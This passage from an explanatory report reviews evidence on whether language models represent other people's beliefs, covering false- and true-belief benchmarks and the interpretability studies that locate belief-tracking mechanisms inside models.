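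Ullman thinks failures like these should outweigh a high average. Suppose a machine gets 100 products such as 5 × 5 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. It has probably memorised the answers, so it would be a mistake to say it has learned 99% of multiplication.

### What newer models pass

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave Sally-Anne stories to Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all much newer than GPT-3.5. All four got full marks on the standard stories. On harder stories, which ask what one character believes about another's belief, only Grok-3-mini lost marks. The researchers also wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's eight principles, because the models might have seen the originals in training. With reasoning switched on, Claude got full marks on five kinds of altered story and no marks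 on the other two, which involved transparent containers and objects placed *on* things instead of in them. Every model failed those two kinds, although GPT-5 got half marks on transparent containers.

In one of the failed stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. Claude's answer is also less clearly wrong than the answer key implies, because Adu comes home expecting the flower on the chest and may well glance there before he notices the suitcase.

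FANToM, which uses conversations that people leave and rejoin, is harder. On its strictest measure, a model gets credit for a set of questions about one fact only if it answers all of them correctly. In 2023, people scored 87.5 out of 100 on this measure, and the best model, GPT-4, scored 12.3. In a 2026 rerun on 174 of the 870 sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. A language model graded the rerun, so the comparison with 2023 is not exact, but the improvement is far too large for the grading to explain.

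In the remaining errors, models attributed either too much knowledge or too little. Claude Opus 4.8 credited Nathaniel with hearing a story that ended before he joined the conversation. GPT-5.5 left Cash off a list of people who knew something, though he had heard the others discuss it. Models did better when they chose between two descriptions of someone's belief than when they listed everyone who knew a fact. Human scores hardly depended on the form of the question.

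One of the "errors" involved a mistaken identity. Collin describes his family's New Year tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, Nina comes in, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition. The answer key has "no", because Nina was not in the room. The model gave the better answer, "yes", because Collin seems to take Nina for Elena. His mistake is the reverse of Mara's, who takes one man for two people. A single flawed item is little evidence of what the model can do in general, but it shows that an answer key based on attendance can penalise a model for an answer that accounts for a confusion about identity.

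### When the character saw the move

Like the tests with Susi's toy, a false-belief story needs a matching version in which the character sees everything, so that a model can't pass by always naming the old place. In 2023, Sean Trott and his colleagues wrote a set of 192 stories that includes these matching versions, with 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. In half of the stories, the character is present when the object is moved. Half end with a statement about belief, such as "John thinks the book is in the", and half with an action, such as "John goes to get the book from the". The stories also differ in which place they mention first and which they mention last.

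*Log-odds* = log P(old place) − log P(new place)

In these tests, an object is moved and a character either sees the move or misses it. A model's score is positive if it gives the old place a higher probability than the new place as the next word, so the score should be positive when the character missed the move and negative when he saw it. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* reports that the score was reliably higher when the character had missed the move in 14 of 41 open-weight models (34%). Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for the 613 people who read the stories. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size.

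That average hides a serious weakness. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) ran 17 open-weight models on the same 192 stories and scored the two kinds separately in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*. Larger models did better when the character had missed the move, but worse when he had seen it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four sizes of OLMo 2, a model with public training data, after its main training on text. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

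| Character | Last sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move | Describes an action | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| Missed the move | "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| Saw the move | Describes an action | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Saw the move | "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |

After the word "thinks", the 13B model named the old location 94% of the time when the character had missed the move, and 81% of the time even when he had watched it. Tested only on the false-belief stories, the model would have looked nearly perfect. Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute this to the verb, which can suggest that the thinker is wrong. They could also shift the 7B model's answers in either direction by strengthening or weakening the part of its internal activity that distinguishes the two wordings. People also find the true-belief stories slightly harder, but the difference is much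 smaller.

Reasoning models can show the same imbalance. De Haan and colleagues reprint results that Hyunwoo Kim and others published in 2025 for a reworded version of ToMi. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, its score on false-belief questions rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its score on true-belief questions fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. The model o1-preview scored 100% on false-belief questions and 36% on true-belief ones. However, longer reasoning raised o1's true-belief score from 37% to 49%. For these models, the first premise holds only if we count just the false-belief questions.

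### Passing without considering what the agent believes

The second premise is more doubtful than the first. Hu and colleagues compare false-belief tests with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on a child's forehead and watches whether the child reaches for it when looking in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test would still be informative about children. Kosinski's dilemma therefore leaves out the possibility that a test can be valid for one kind of test-taker and not for another, because what a pass shows depends on how else the test-taker could have passed. Ullman adds that children hear only a tiny fraction of the amount of language a model is trained on.

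This objection has force only if someone can say how a language model could pass without representing what the agent believes. One suggestion is that it relies on word statistics. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly say that Anne will look in the kitchen merely because forks are usually in kitchens. The verb "thinks" is another such cue. But calling a success "only statistics" is not enough, because everything a language model can do comes from training on text. The objection has to identify a particular cue and a story in which that cue would lead to the wrong answer. The OLMo 2 results meet this requirement. The wider study of 41 models also found that these cues don't fully explain how people answer. The word "thinks" affected people about as much as it affected models, but whether the character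 had seen the move affected people more than it affected any of the models.

A model might also have memorised the stories. Kosinski wrote new ones for this reason. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo's training data for the 192 stories and did not find them. New sentences can still follow a familiar plot, as Claude's remark about "a classic false belief task" suggests. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which a company trains its model on the examples that critics have published. The model then gets those examples right, as a pupil could memorise the answer to 213 × 261 without learning to multiply. Outsiders can't check for this in a closed model that its developer keeps updating.

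The most serious rival needs no memorised story or telltale word. It is the rule that people believe things are as they last saw them, which is much like Butterfill and Apperly's registration. A model could apply the rule in three steps:

1. For each event in the story, note which characters were present.
2. For each character, keep only the events that he or she was present for.
3. Answer from the latest of these events that concerns the thing in question.

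The rule gives "under the flowerpot" for Mara's key, and it would give "in the shed" if she had stayed at home. It therefore passes both the false-belief story and its true-belief counterpart, and it works equally well on new stories.

As with registration, the procedure fails when Mara wants to hand Finch a letter. Her part of the record places Mr Okafor at his desk but has no entry for Finch, so the third step gives no answer. Copying Mr Okafor's entry to Finch would predict that she goes next door, which is wrong if she doesn't know that they are the same man. Always keeping the two names separate would be wrong if she does know. A list of what she has witnessed is not enough to decide between these options.

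A model that applied the last-seen rule would track part of Mara's epistemic state, since what people have witnessed is a large part of what they know. The second premise may well be true if "represents the agent's epistemic state" means only this, but it is false if the phrase means representing what the agent believes and is ignorant of in general. The argument seems stronger than it is because readers can easily accept the premise in the weaker sense and then read the conclusion in the stronger one.

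### Stating what someone knows and using it

A system that represents what an agent knows and believes should be able to use that representation to answer more than one kind of question. *SimpleToM*, a benchmark that Gu, Tafjord and colleagues introduced in 2024 and later extended to newer models, tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary takes it to the supermarket checkout. The model answers three questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

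The last-seen rule doesn't help here because the story doesn't say what Mary has or hasn't seen. A model has to infer that nobody can see through the can. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the 21 models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
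| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

The scores in the first column show real success, and on a task that goes beyond the story of Maxi's chocolate. But most of the models then answered the other questions as if Mary knew about the mould, like the children who could say what Heinz didn't know but failed to use that fact. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Asked to predict what her neighbour would do, GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, wrote that the neighbour would keep a safe distance because of the snake.

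Newer models did not steadily close this gap. GPT-5 did slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at predicting what people would do, and o1-preview did better than both. Scores on the third question make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because "reasonable" is ambiguous. A model might be judging Mary's purchase of mouldy crisps by the facts, which make it a bad idea, instead of by what she knew. The second question doesn't have this ambiguity.

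Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question raised its scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it. GPT-4o rose from 49.5% to 82.8% on prediction, but only from 15.3% to 42.2% on judgement. A general instruction to think step by step helped both models less. So Claude could draw the right conclusion from Mary's ignorance when the prompt mentioned it, but often did not take it into account otherwise.

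Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, had models act on beliefs in a game. The model plays A, who teams up with B against C and D. The players watch one another put objects in containers and move them, except when they are out of the room. At the end of a scene, the model learns which player must name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns a point. Before that player answers, A can give up half a point to tell someone what is in a container or to ask someone, or A can pass and keep the half-point. If B must answer and missed a change to the container's contents, A should tell B what is in it. If B's belief is still correct, A should pass.

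Ackerman tested 28 models and 10 people. When asked only what B believed, the more capable models, without written reasoning, correctly gave the content of B's false belief 99.7% of the time. When models of this kind had to choose an action in scenes that contrasted true and false beliefs, they were right 64.3% of the time on average. GPT-5.2 scored 98.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 only 60%. The 99.7% and 64.3% figures are not fully comparable, because the first covers only scenes in which B was wrong. The most common mistake again involved a true belief. Models told B something that B already correctly believed.

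The models had understood the rules of the game, since their average score rose from 64.3% to 97.4% when Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. When they could reason before acting, the best models were also nearly perfect on the original version. Newer models largely closed the gap in this game, unlike in *SimpleToM*.

Ackerman also made some scenes harder in two ways. Extra events that changed nobody's beliefs made little difference to models that answered without reasoning, but extra changes in what a player knew or believed lowered their scores. This is evidence against the models relying on a memorised plot, and it suggests that they were updating something for each player. But a record of who last saw what would also need updating at each of these changes. Players in this game miss information only when they are out of the room, so the last-seen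 rule, with a note of who stayed behind, would be enough to play it perfectly.

The models were worst at recognising when they lacked the information to answer. If A left the room while others stayed, they might have changed the container's contents, so A should have asked B before answering. Without reasoning, no model did much better than chance at this, whereas people found it about as easy as the other parts of the test. One explanation is that the models treated the story as a complete account of events, although in this game it described only what A could see.

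### GPT-4o on fruit and films

If a model predicts that Jason will cross the room because he wants an orange, seeing him cross the room should lead it to infer that he wants one. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent in this way. They tested the May 2024 version in November 2024.

In the first task, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has a belief about what each container holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. The model has to predict which container he will open. Walking to the basket makes sense only if he thinks it holds a fruit he likes and the box doesn't, which is true in four of the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes. What is really in the containers shouldn't affect the prediction. GPT-4o's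 answers agreed better with a simple program that takes Jason's beliefs, his tastes and the distance into account than with versions that ignored one or more of these.

The second task had the same structure in a new setting. Jason is at a film festival, where one film starts in five minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both. GPT-4o's predictions again agreed best with the full program, but less closely than in the first task. Its predictions in the two tasks correlated at 0.48, although Muchovej and colleagues had expected a correlation close to 1. The correlation between tasks was 0.78 when the model inferred beliefs from actions and 0.18 when it inferred desires.

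They then checked whether GPT-4o's inferences matched its predictions, for example whether a belief it had inferred from Jason's choice of the basket would also lead it to predict that choice. The two did not fully agree in either setting, even on a lenient measure that accepted any belief or desire that would lead to the same choice. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions and inferences are unrelated, and that it lacks a theory of mind.

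That conclusion is too strong, because answers that don't fit together perfectly can still be related, and a correlation of 0.78 for beliefs is substantial. The two tasks also may not be equivalent. Someone might walk 50 steps for an orange but refuse to wait another 85 minutes for a romance, so a consistent predictor could be less confident about the second film than about the basket. The study compared the model with a program, so it does not show how consistent people would be. It shows that a model can give sensible answers in one setting and weaker ones when the setting changes, which a single false-belief task could not reveal. Muchovej and colleagues expected other models to behave similarly, but tested only GPT-4o. Ackerman's results suggest that models with time to reason have become much better at acting on beliefs, while GPT-5's score on *SimpleToM* shows that the problem remained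 in 2025.

### Did the models misread the scene?

A model can fail a false-belief story for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, examined one of Ullman's changes, the transparent container. In their version, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream with a "jam" label, reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They added one piece of information at a time to find out which inference the models were missing. Each percentage comes from 14 scenarios with 20 attempts at each.

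| Change or addition to the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 20.4 |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 18.6 | 20.0 |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 18.9 | 20.4 |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 37.1 | 40.4 |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54.3 | 89.6 |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27.1 |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 55.7 |

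Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. GPT-4 did much better only when the story said that Anna recognised the contents. The last two rows are controls. Both add similar words, and one also mentions a mental state of Anna's, but neither helped nearly as much. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it, and was not just matching a familiar pattern.

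This defends GPT-4 only in part. "She recognises what is inside" comes close to stating what Anna believes, so adding it removes most of the inference that the test was meant to measure. As Pi and colleagues accept, working out what people know from what they can see is arguably part of theory of mind. The explanation also doesn't cover all of Ullman's changes, because a model needs no special knowledge of transparent plastic to realise that Mark knows where he put the cat.

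Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by James Strachan and others in which people also did worse on changes like Ullman's than on the original stories, though the models did worse still. A long or strange story tests memory and attention as well as an understanding of beliefs, so a model that fails doesn't necessarily lack that understanding.

De Haan and colleagues argue that models without reasoning often have the ability to solve these stories, and that reasoning makes them apply it more reliably. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "Nike shoes" and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked "Why?", it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had put the toys in the box himself.

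A fair reply to Ullman's comparison with multiplication is that someone who reliably multiplies two-digit numbers but slips with longer ones can still multiply, up to a point. The kind of error helps distinguish a limited ability from a memorised answer. People who lose track of a calculation get various wrong results and usually have some doubt about them. GPT-3.5 gave one stereotyped answer to nearly every altered story, mostly with a probability above 90%. Claude's error looks more like a slip, because Claude corrected it after a single "Why?"

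### The same answers by a different route

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having a theory of mind". Hu and colleagues describe the ability as a mapping *f* from what someone does, *A*, to the mental states that an observer infers, *M*:

*f*(*A*) = *M*

Whether a model gives the same answers as people is a separate question from whether it reaches them by the same computation. A lookup table of products matches people's answers to every multiplication it contains, but it doesn't do the steps people do to work out a long one. Most studies that credit models with a theory of mind compare answers. Most critics, including Ullman, use altered stories to argue that the computations differ, which can be true even when the answers on standard tests match.

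Hu and colleagues want researchers to focus on the computation, since nobody could list every situation in which people reason about minds. That seems right, but the argument about Mara doesn't require a model to use the same computation as people. A model could represent what she does and does not know by a method no person uses. Similarly, Muchovej and colleagues ask whether a model's predictions and inferences fit each other rather than whether they match people's.

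Matching people's answers on the standard stories isn't enough to show that a model represents beliefs. A model that represents Maxi's beliefs and one that applies the last-seen rule would give the same answers to the story of Maxi's chocolate and its true-belief version. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find stories on which the candidate methods give different answers, such as Mara's letter to Finch, or look for the representation inside the model.

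Children who pass the false-belief test also tend to pass simplified tests of identity, so psychologists have some reason to expect that a child who passes the first will pass the second. Neither the studies of false belief nor those of coherence tested whether the same holds for language models. Researchers would have to give the same models both kinds of story, each with its control, and check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other.

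## How models encode an agent's belief internally

Researchers who have access to a model's trained parameters can examine the calculation behind its answer, as well as the answer itself.

A language model divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations. It revises these lists in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model predicts the next token from the last token's list, so any information in the story that affects the answer has to reach that list.

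### Reading a belief and changing it

To build a probe, researchers run a model on many stories, record its activations and train a small classifier to recover some fact from the activations, such as whether Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard. If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain enough information to work out that fact, but the model may not use that information.

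A probe may also detect something that only coincides with what researchers are looking for. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe earlier probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. The training sentences included "Penguins can fly" but none with "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Similarly, the probe that sorted GPT-2's "wants" sentences perfectly did so by detecting the verb.

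In a causal intervention, researchers change a model's activations while it is running and check whether its answer changes. They can delete some of the activations, push them in a chosen direction (steering), or replace them with activations from another story (patching). Suppose two stories differ only in whether Maxi saw the move. If copying a small set of activations from the first story into the second changes the answer from "cupboard" to "drawer", those activations helped produce the answer. But a large enough change could also force a new answer through a process the model doesn't normally use, so careful studies compare each change with a random one of the same size.

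### The barista's milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used both methods. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers gave Mistral-7B the story followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and trained probes on each attention head to predict whether Noor would accept the statement and whether it was true.

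Many attention heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Most carried no information about Noor's view, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers identified it correctly more than 80% of the time. The researchers then steered the most informative heads while the model answered questions about what characters believed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the character saw the change and when the character missed it, as well as the percentage of scenarios in which the model got both versions right. It includes a second model, DeepSeek-7B.

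| Direction of steering | Mistral: saw | Mistral: missed | Mistral: both right | DeepSeek: saw | DeepSeek: missed | DeepSeek: both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| "The character believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "it is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| "The character believes it, and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

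In the third row, the probes could read the character's belief from these heads, but steering along the direction they found barely changed the answers, so probing alone is not enough to show what affects them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's stronger signal about the facts outweighed the effect of steering. Steering towards the combination of a belief and its falsity doubled Mistral's score on the stories in which the character missed the change.

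With the same steering, DeepSeek got more false-belief questions right but more true-belief questions wrong, and the share of scenarios it got right in both versions hardly changed. The steering seems mostly to have made DeepSeek more likely to treat characters as mistaken. Mistral's results are better evidence that steering helped, because the share it got right in both versions rose from 31% to 58%.

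These representations are also fragile. According to the textbook chapter *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* by Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that the representations become more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. But irrelevant changes to the prompt still disrupted what the probes could read about a character's belief, while information about the facts stayed fairly stable.

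A more recent experiment separated information about beliefs from information about facts by switching off attention heads. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that plans and runs such studies itself. The system told Pythia-1B, a small model, that someone held a false belief, then asked about either the belief or the fact. Switching off one head lowered accuracy on the belief questions from 86% to 34% but left accuracy on the factual questions at 71%. Switching off three other heads lowered accuracy on the factual questions from 78% to 21%, while accuracy on the belief questions rose to 100%. So the two kinds of answer depend on different parts of the model. However, the text stated the belief outright, so the head that mattered for belief questions may simply copy the answer from it.

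### How a model looks up what Bob believes

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the whole calculation by which a model works out a character's belief in simple stories whose characters act separately. Bob fills one opaque container, say a bottle, with beer, and Carla fills another, say a cup, with coffee. The model is then asked what one of them believes a container holds. If neither can see what the other does, the right answer about the other's container is "unknown".

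The researchers call the method they found a lookback. It works rather like a cloakroom, where the attendant pins one copy of a number to a coat and gives the owner another. The owner doesn't carry the coat around, but can get it back later by presenting the number. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the steps are:

1. **Numbering.** The model marks each character and each object as the first or second of its kind in the story. These marks are at the words for the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34.
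2. **Binding.** It copies the marks for Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", which also has a mark of its own as the first drink. The three now belong together. This information is at the drink words in layers 33 to 38.
3. **Finding the right drink.** When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, copies of their marks reach the last token. The model matches them with the marks at "beer" and retrieves "first drink", but not yet the word itself.
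4. **Fetching the word.** Between layers 52 and 56, it uses "first drink" to look back at the story a second time and retrieves "beer".

The evidence for the last two steps comes from an intervention. The answer to the original question was "coffee", the second drink in its story. The researchers copied in last-token activations from another story, where the answer was "tea", the first drink. When they copied the activations after layer 56, the model output "tea" in all 80 test cases, so it had already retrieved the word by then. When they copied them from layers 34 to 52, it output "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but not the answer to either question. The activations from these layers therefore carried an instruction to retrieve the first drink, which the model applied to the original story.

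To test the binding, the researchers also swapped the marks at the two drink words without changing the question. This made the model name the other drink. They ran these tests only on stories the model had answered correctly, and found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

The model uses another lookback when the story says that one character can see another, as in "Bob can observe Carla's actions." It forms a mark for this relation at that sentence and later uses the mark to retrieve information about Carla when the question is about Bob. To test this, the researchers took a story in which one character could not see the other and copied in activations from a version in which he could. Replacing activations at the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23, or at the question after layer 31, changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink he would have seen.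 Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when they replaced activations in both places. This would be expected if the model was matching two copies of the mark in those layers, since replacing only one would leave them mismatched. The retrieved information seems to be the mark for Carla, although stories with only two characters are not enough to confirm this.

This is good evidence that these models do more than recall the plot of a familiar story. Their method, though, is close to the last-seen rule. The models record who did what to which object, then add what a character could observe to that character's record. Like the last-seen rule, this method does not depend on whether Mara knows who Finch is.

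Numbering by order also works less well in longer texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) gave nine models lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked questions such as "Who loves pie?" In lists of 20 groups, each linking three items, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour in the middle. Models also retrieved an item through the word paired with it, or through a direct pointer to the item itself. A simulation combining all three methods agreed 95% with the models' next-word probabilities. The lists don't involve false beliefs, but the finding matters for Mara because a model that retrieves items through words might treat "Finch" and "Mr Okafor" as separate entries simply because the words differ.

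### One slot for the value and a switch for whose view it is

In Bob and Carla's stories, the model has to work out what someone believes. A model must also keep that belief separate from the facts when the two conflict. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied this with short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Both colours appear, in varying order, so a model can't do well by repeating the only colour mentioned or the last one.

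A natural guess is that the model stores "blue" with a label saying that it is Anna's belief, and "red" with a label saying that it is a fact. The researchers looked for the small part of the activations that controls the colour in the answer. They found it by copying parts of the activations from one text into another until the answer changed to the other text's colour. They call this part the value slot. If it contained the label, the part that controls answers about Anna should have had little effect on answers about the facts. In fact it affected both almost equally:

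| Model | Correct about Anna (%) | Correct about the facts (%) | Effect on the other kind of question, relative to its own kind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98 | 100 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 97 | 89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90 | 97 | 87 |

Whether the model reported a belief or a fact depended on activations at the end of the question, which the researchers call a router. They copied these activations into the text about Anna's cup from a text about what someone believed about an object of a different colour, such as a green hat. The model then gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be, whereas it would have answered "green" if the copied activations had carried the colour itself. Copying from a text about the facts made it give the cup's real colour. Both changes worked in every test case in all three models, and the answer was never the other object's colour. The routers for belief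 and fact are largely separate, since using the wrong one produced at most 28% of the right one's effect.

Steele and colleagues also removed the routers without copying anything in, to check that models normally rely on them. Removing the matching router from OLMo-2-7B lowered its accuracy about beliefs from 95.6% to zero and its accuracy about the facts from 100% to 2.2%. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 60% to zero for beliefs and from 77% to 2% for facts. Removing a random part of the same size had little effect.

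In the same study, a probe on the activations at a colour word in one version of Qwen2.5-7B could tell perfectly whether the word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about the facts. But the part of the activations that controls the colour of the answer does not carry this information, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the model tells belief from fact by labelling the colour.

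The same part of the model's activations also holds beliefs that the model has to infer. In another set of texts, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. In about 99% of cases, changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about what she believed. In models without instruction training, the part of the activations that controlled one kind of belief, stated or inferred, had 74% to 97% as much effect on the other. Models with about 3 billion parameters could not reliably infer beliefs like Carol's without examples, but models with 7 billion could.

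The router handles departures from fact in general, not just Anna's beliefs. *One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports that a router trained only on beliefs also controls answers about counterfactual situations, and vice versa. A model has to make a similar distinction when a flower is red in reality but purple in a painting. The texts about belief and fact have only one believer, so they don't show how a model would separate Anna's belief from Ben's. Their wording comes from a few templates, and accuracy varied between samples for the smaller Qwen models, though not for Qwen2.5-14B.

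Selecting the wrong viewpoint can explain some mistakes by newer models. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. When a model answered correctly, preventing it from using the paragraph that settled the question cut the probability of its answer by a factor of more than 160,000 (a drop of 12 to 17 units in log-probability). On questions with four people, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen3's were correct answers to a shorter question, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. In most of these cases, the paragraph with the largest effect was the one that settled the shorter question, so the models were using evidence from the story about the wrong person's view.

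### When does a representation count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for deciding whether something inside a model is enough like a belief to be called one. Each criterion is a matter of degree. They wrote the criteria for a model's own beliefs, and the right-hand column adapts them to beliefs that a model attributes to someone else.

| Criterion | For a model's own belief | For a belief it attributes to Mara |
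|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What researchers decode is mostly true, on questions the model should know about | What they decode matches what Mara believes, true or not |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | The model relies on it to answer questions about Mara |
| Coherence | The beliefs are consistent, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning leaves them the same | Rewording leaves them the same if Mara would recognise that the sentences are equivalent |
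| Uniformity | The representation takes the same form across subjects | It takes the same form across subjects and across people |

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied the original criteria to models' own beliefs. Large models did well on accuracy, and coherence was moderate. Steering along the directions the probes found reliably changed behaviour, which supports the use criterion. Probes trained on varied subjects found a direction for truth that was consistent across subjects, as the uniformity criterion requires.

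For attributed beliefs, the evidence is strongest on use. In the lookback and router experiments, changing specific activations changed what models said about a character, and removing the routers left models unable to answer. Accuracy looks good in simple stories, but Prakash and colleagues selected stories that the model had answered correctly, so their results can't show how often it succeeds. Uniformity has partial support. Directions that Zhu and colleagues found with questions about belief also raised Mistral's score on predicting a mistaken character's actions, from 30% to 40%. Steele and colleagues got similar results when they replaced colours with materials. But all of these experiments concern beliefs about matters such as what a container holds or what colour something is.

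The coherence criterion causes problems in cases like Mara's and Ravi's. Herrmann and Levinstein want a measured belief to stay the same when two sentences describe the same state of affairs, as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" do. That is sensible for a model that knows the sentences are equivalent. But if the criterion were applied unchanged to Ravi, a model that represents him as believing that his oven is at 200°C would also have to represent him as believing that it is at 392°F, which would be wrong because he doesn't know that the two temperatures are the same.

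The adapted version avoids this because Ravi would recognise that the sentences about the cup and the dog are equivalent, but not that those about the oven are. None of these experiments tested the adapted version. The sensitivity to irrelevant prompt changes is evidence against coherence on either version.

### Two entries for one man

Each object in these belief-tracking experiments has one name, so we can only infer what the results imply about Mara. A model would need to do more than route between her beliefs and the facts. Mara believes that Finch lives abroad and that Mr Okafor lives next door, so a model that selected her beliefs would still have to choose between two entries for one man. In its own representation of the facts, the model should link both names to the same man.

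The lookback mechanism might supply separate entries for "Mr Okafor" and "Finch" without using any information about what Mara knows. If the model numbers people as their names appear, the two names could get different numbers. The model would then answer correctly by default when Mara doesn't know that Mr Okafor is Finch. It would need a further step to connect the names when the question was about the facts, or when Mara knew who Finch was.

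Famous names could cause the opposite problem. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports neurons in early layers that respond to one particular person or thing, even when its name is misspelled, abbreviated or in another language. If "Samuel Clemens" and "Mark Twain" activate the same neuron, the model may have merged the two names before it processes whose belief is at issue. It would then have to separate them to represent Mara's beliefs. However, the reported tests don't cover pseudonyms, which are a much harder case than different spellings of one name.

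An experiment could show which of these things happens. Here is a possible story:

> Mr Okafor writes a column under the name Finch. His neighbour Mara does not know this. She has read that Finch wears a blue scarf every day. This morning she sees Mr Okafor in a red scarf.

The correct answers are that Finch's scarf is red and that Mara would say it is blue. A model could give these answers whether its own representation of the facts has one entry for the man, accessible by either name, or two entries that both list his scarf as red.

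To find out, researchers could locate the activations from which the model retrieves the colour of Mr Okafor's scarf and replace "red" with "green" there. They would make the change late enough that the model had already processed the story, because changing the word at the start would be no different from editing the text. If the model has one entry in its own view and two in Mara's, its answers should change as follows:

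| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is Finch's scarf this morning? | Red | Green |
| What would Mara say if asked about Mr Okafor's scarf? | Red | Green |
| What would Mara say if asked about Finch's scarf? | Blue | Blue |
| The same question, if Mara knows who Finch is | Red | Green |

If the first answer stayed red, the model would probably have two entries that happened to agree. If the third answer became green, the change would have affected Mara's idea of Finch, and her two entries would not be separate. The last row is a control for a model that always links "Finch" with the blue scarf because the two appear together.

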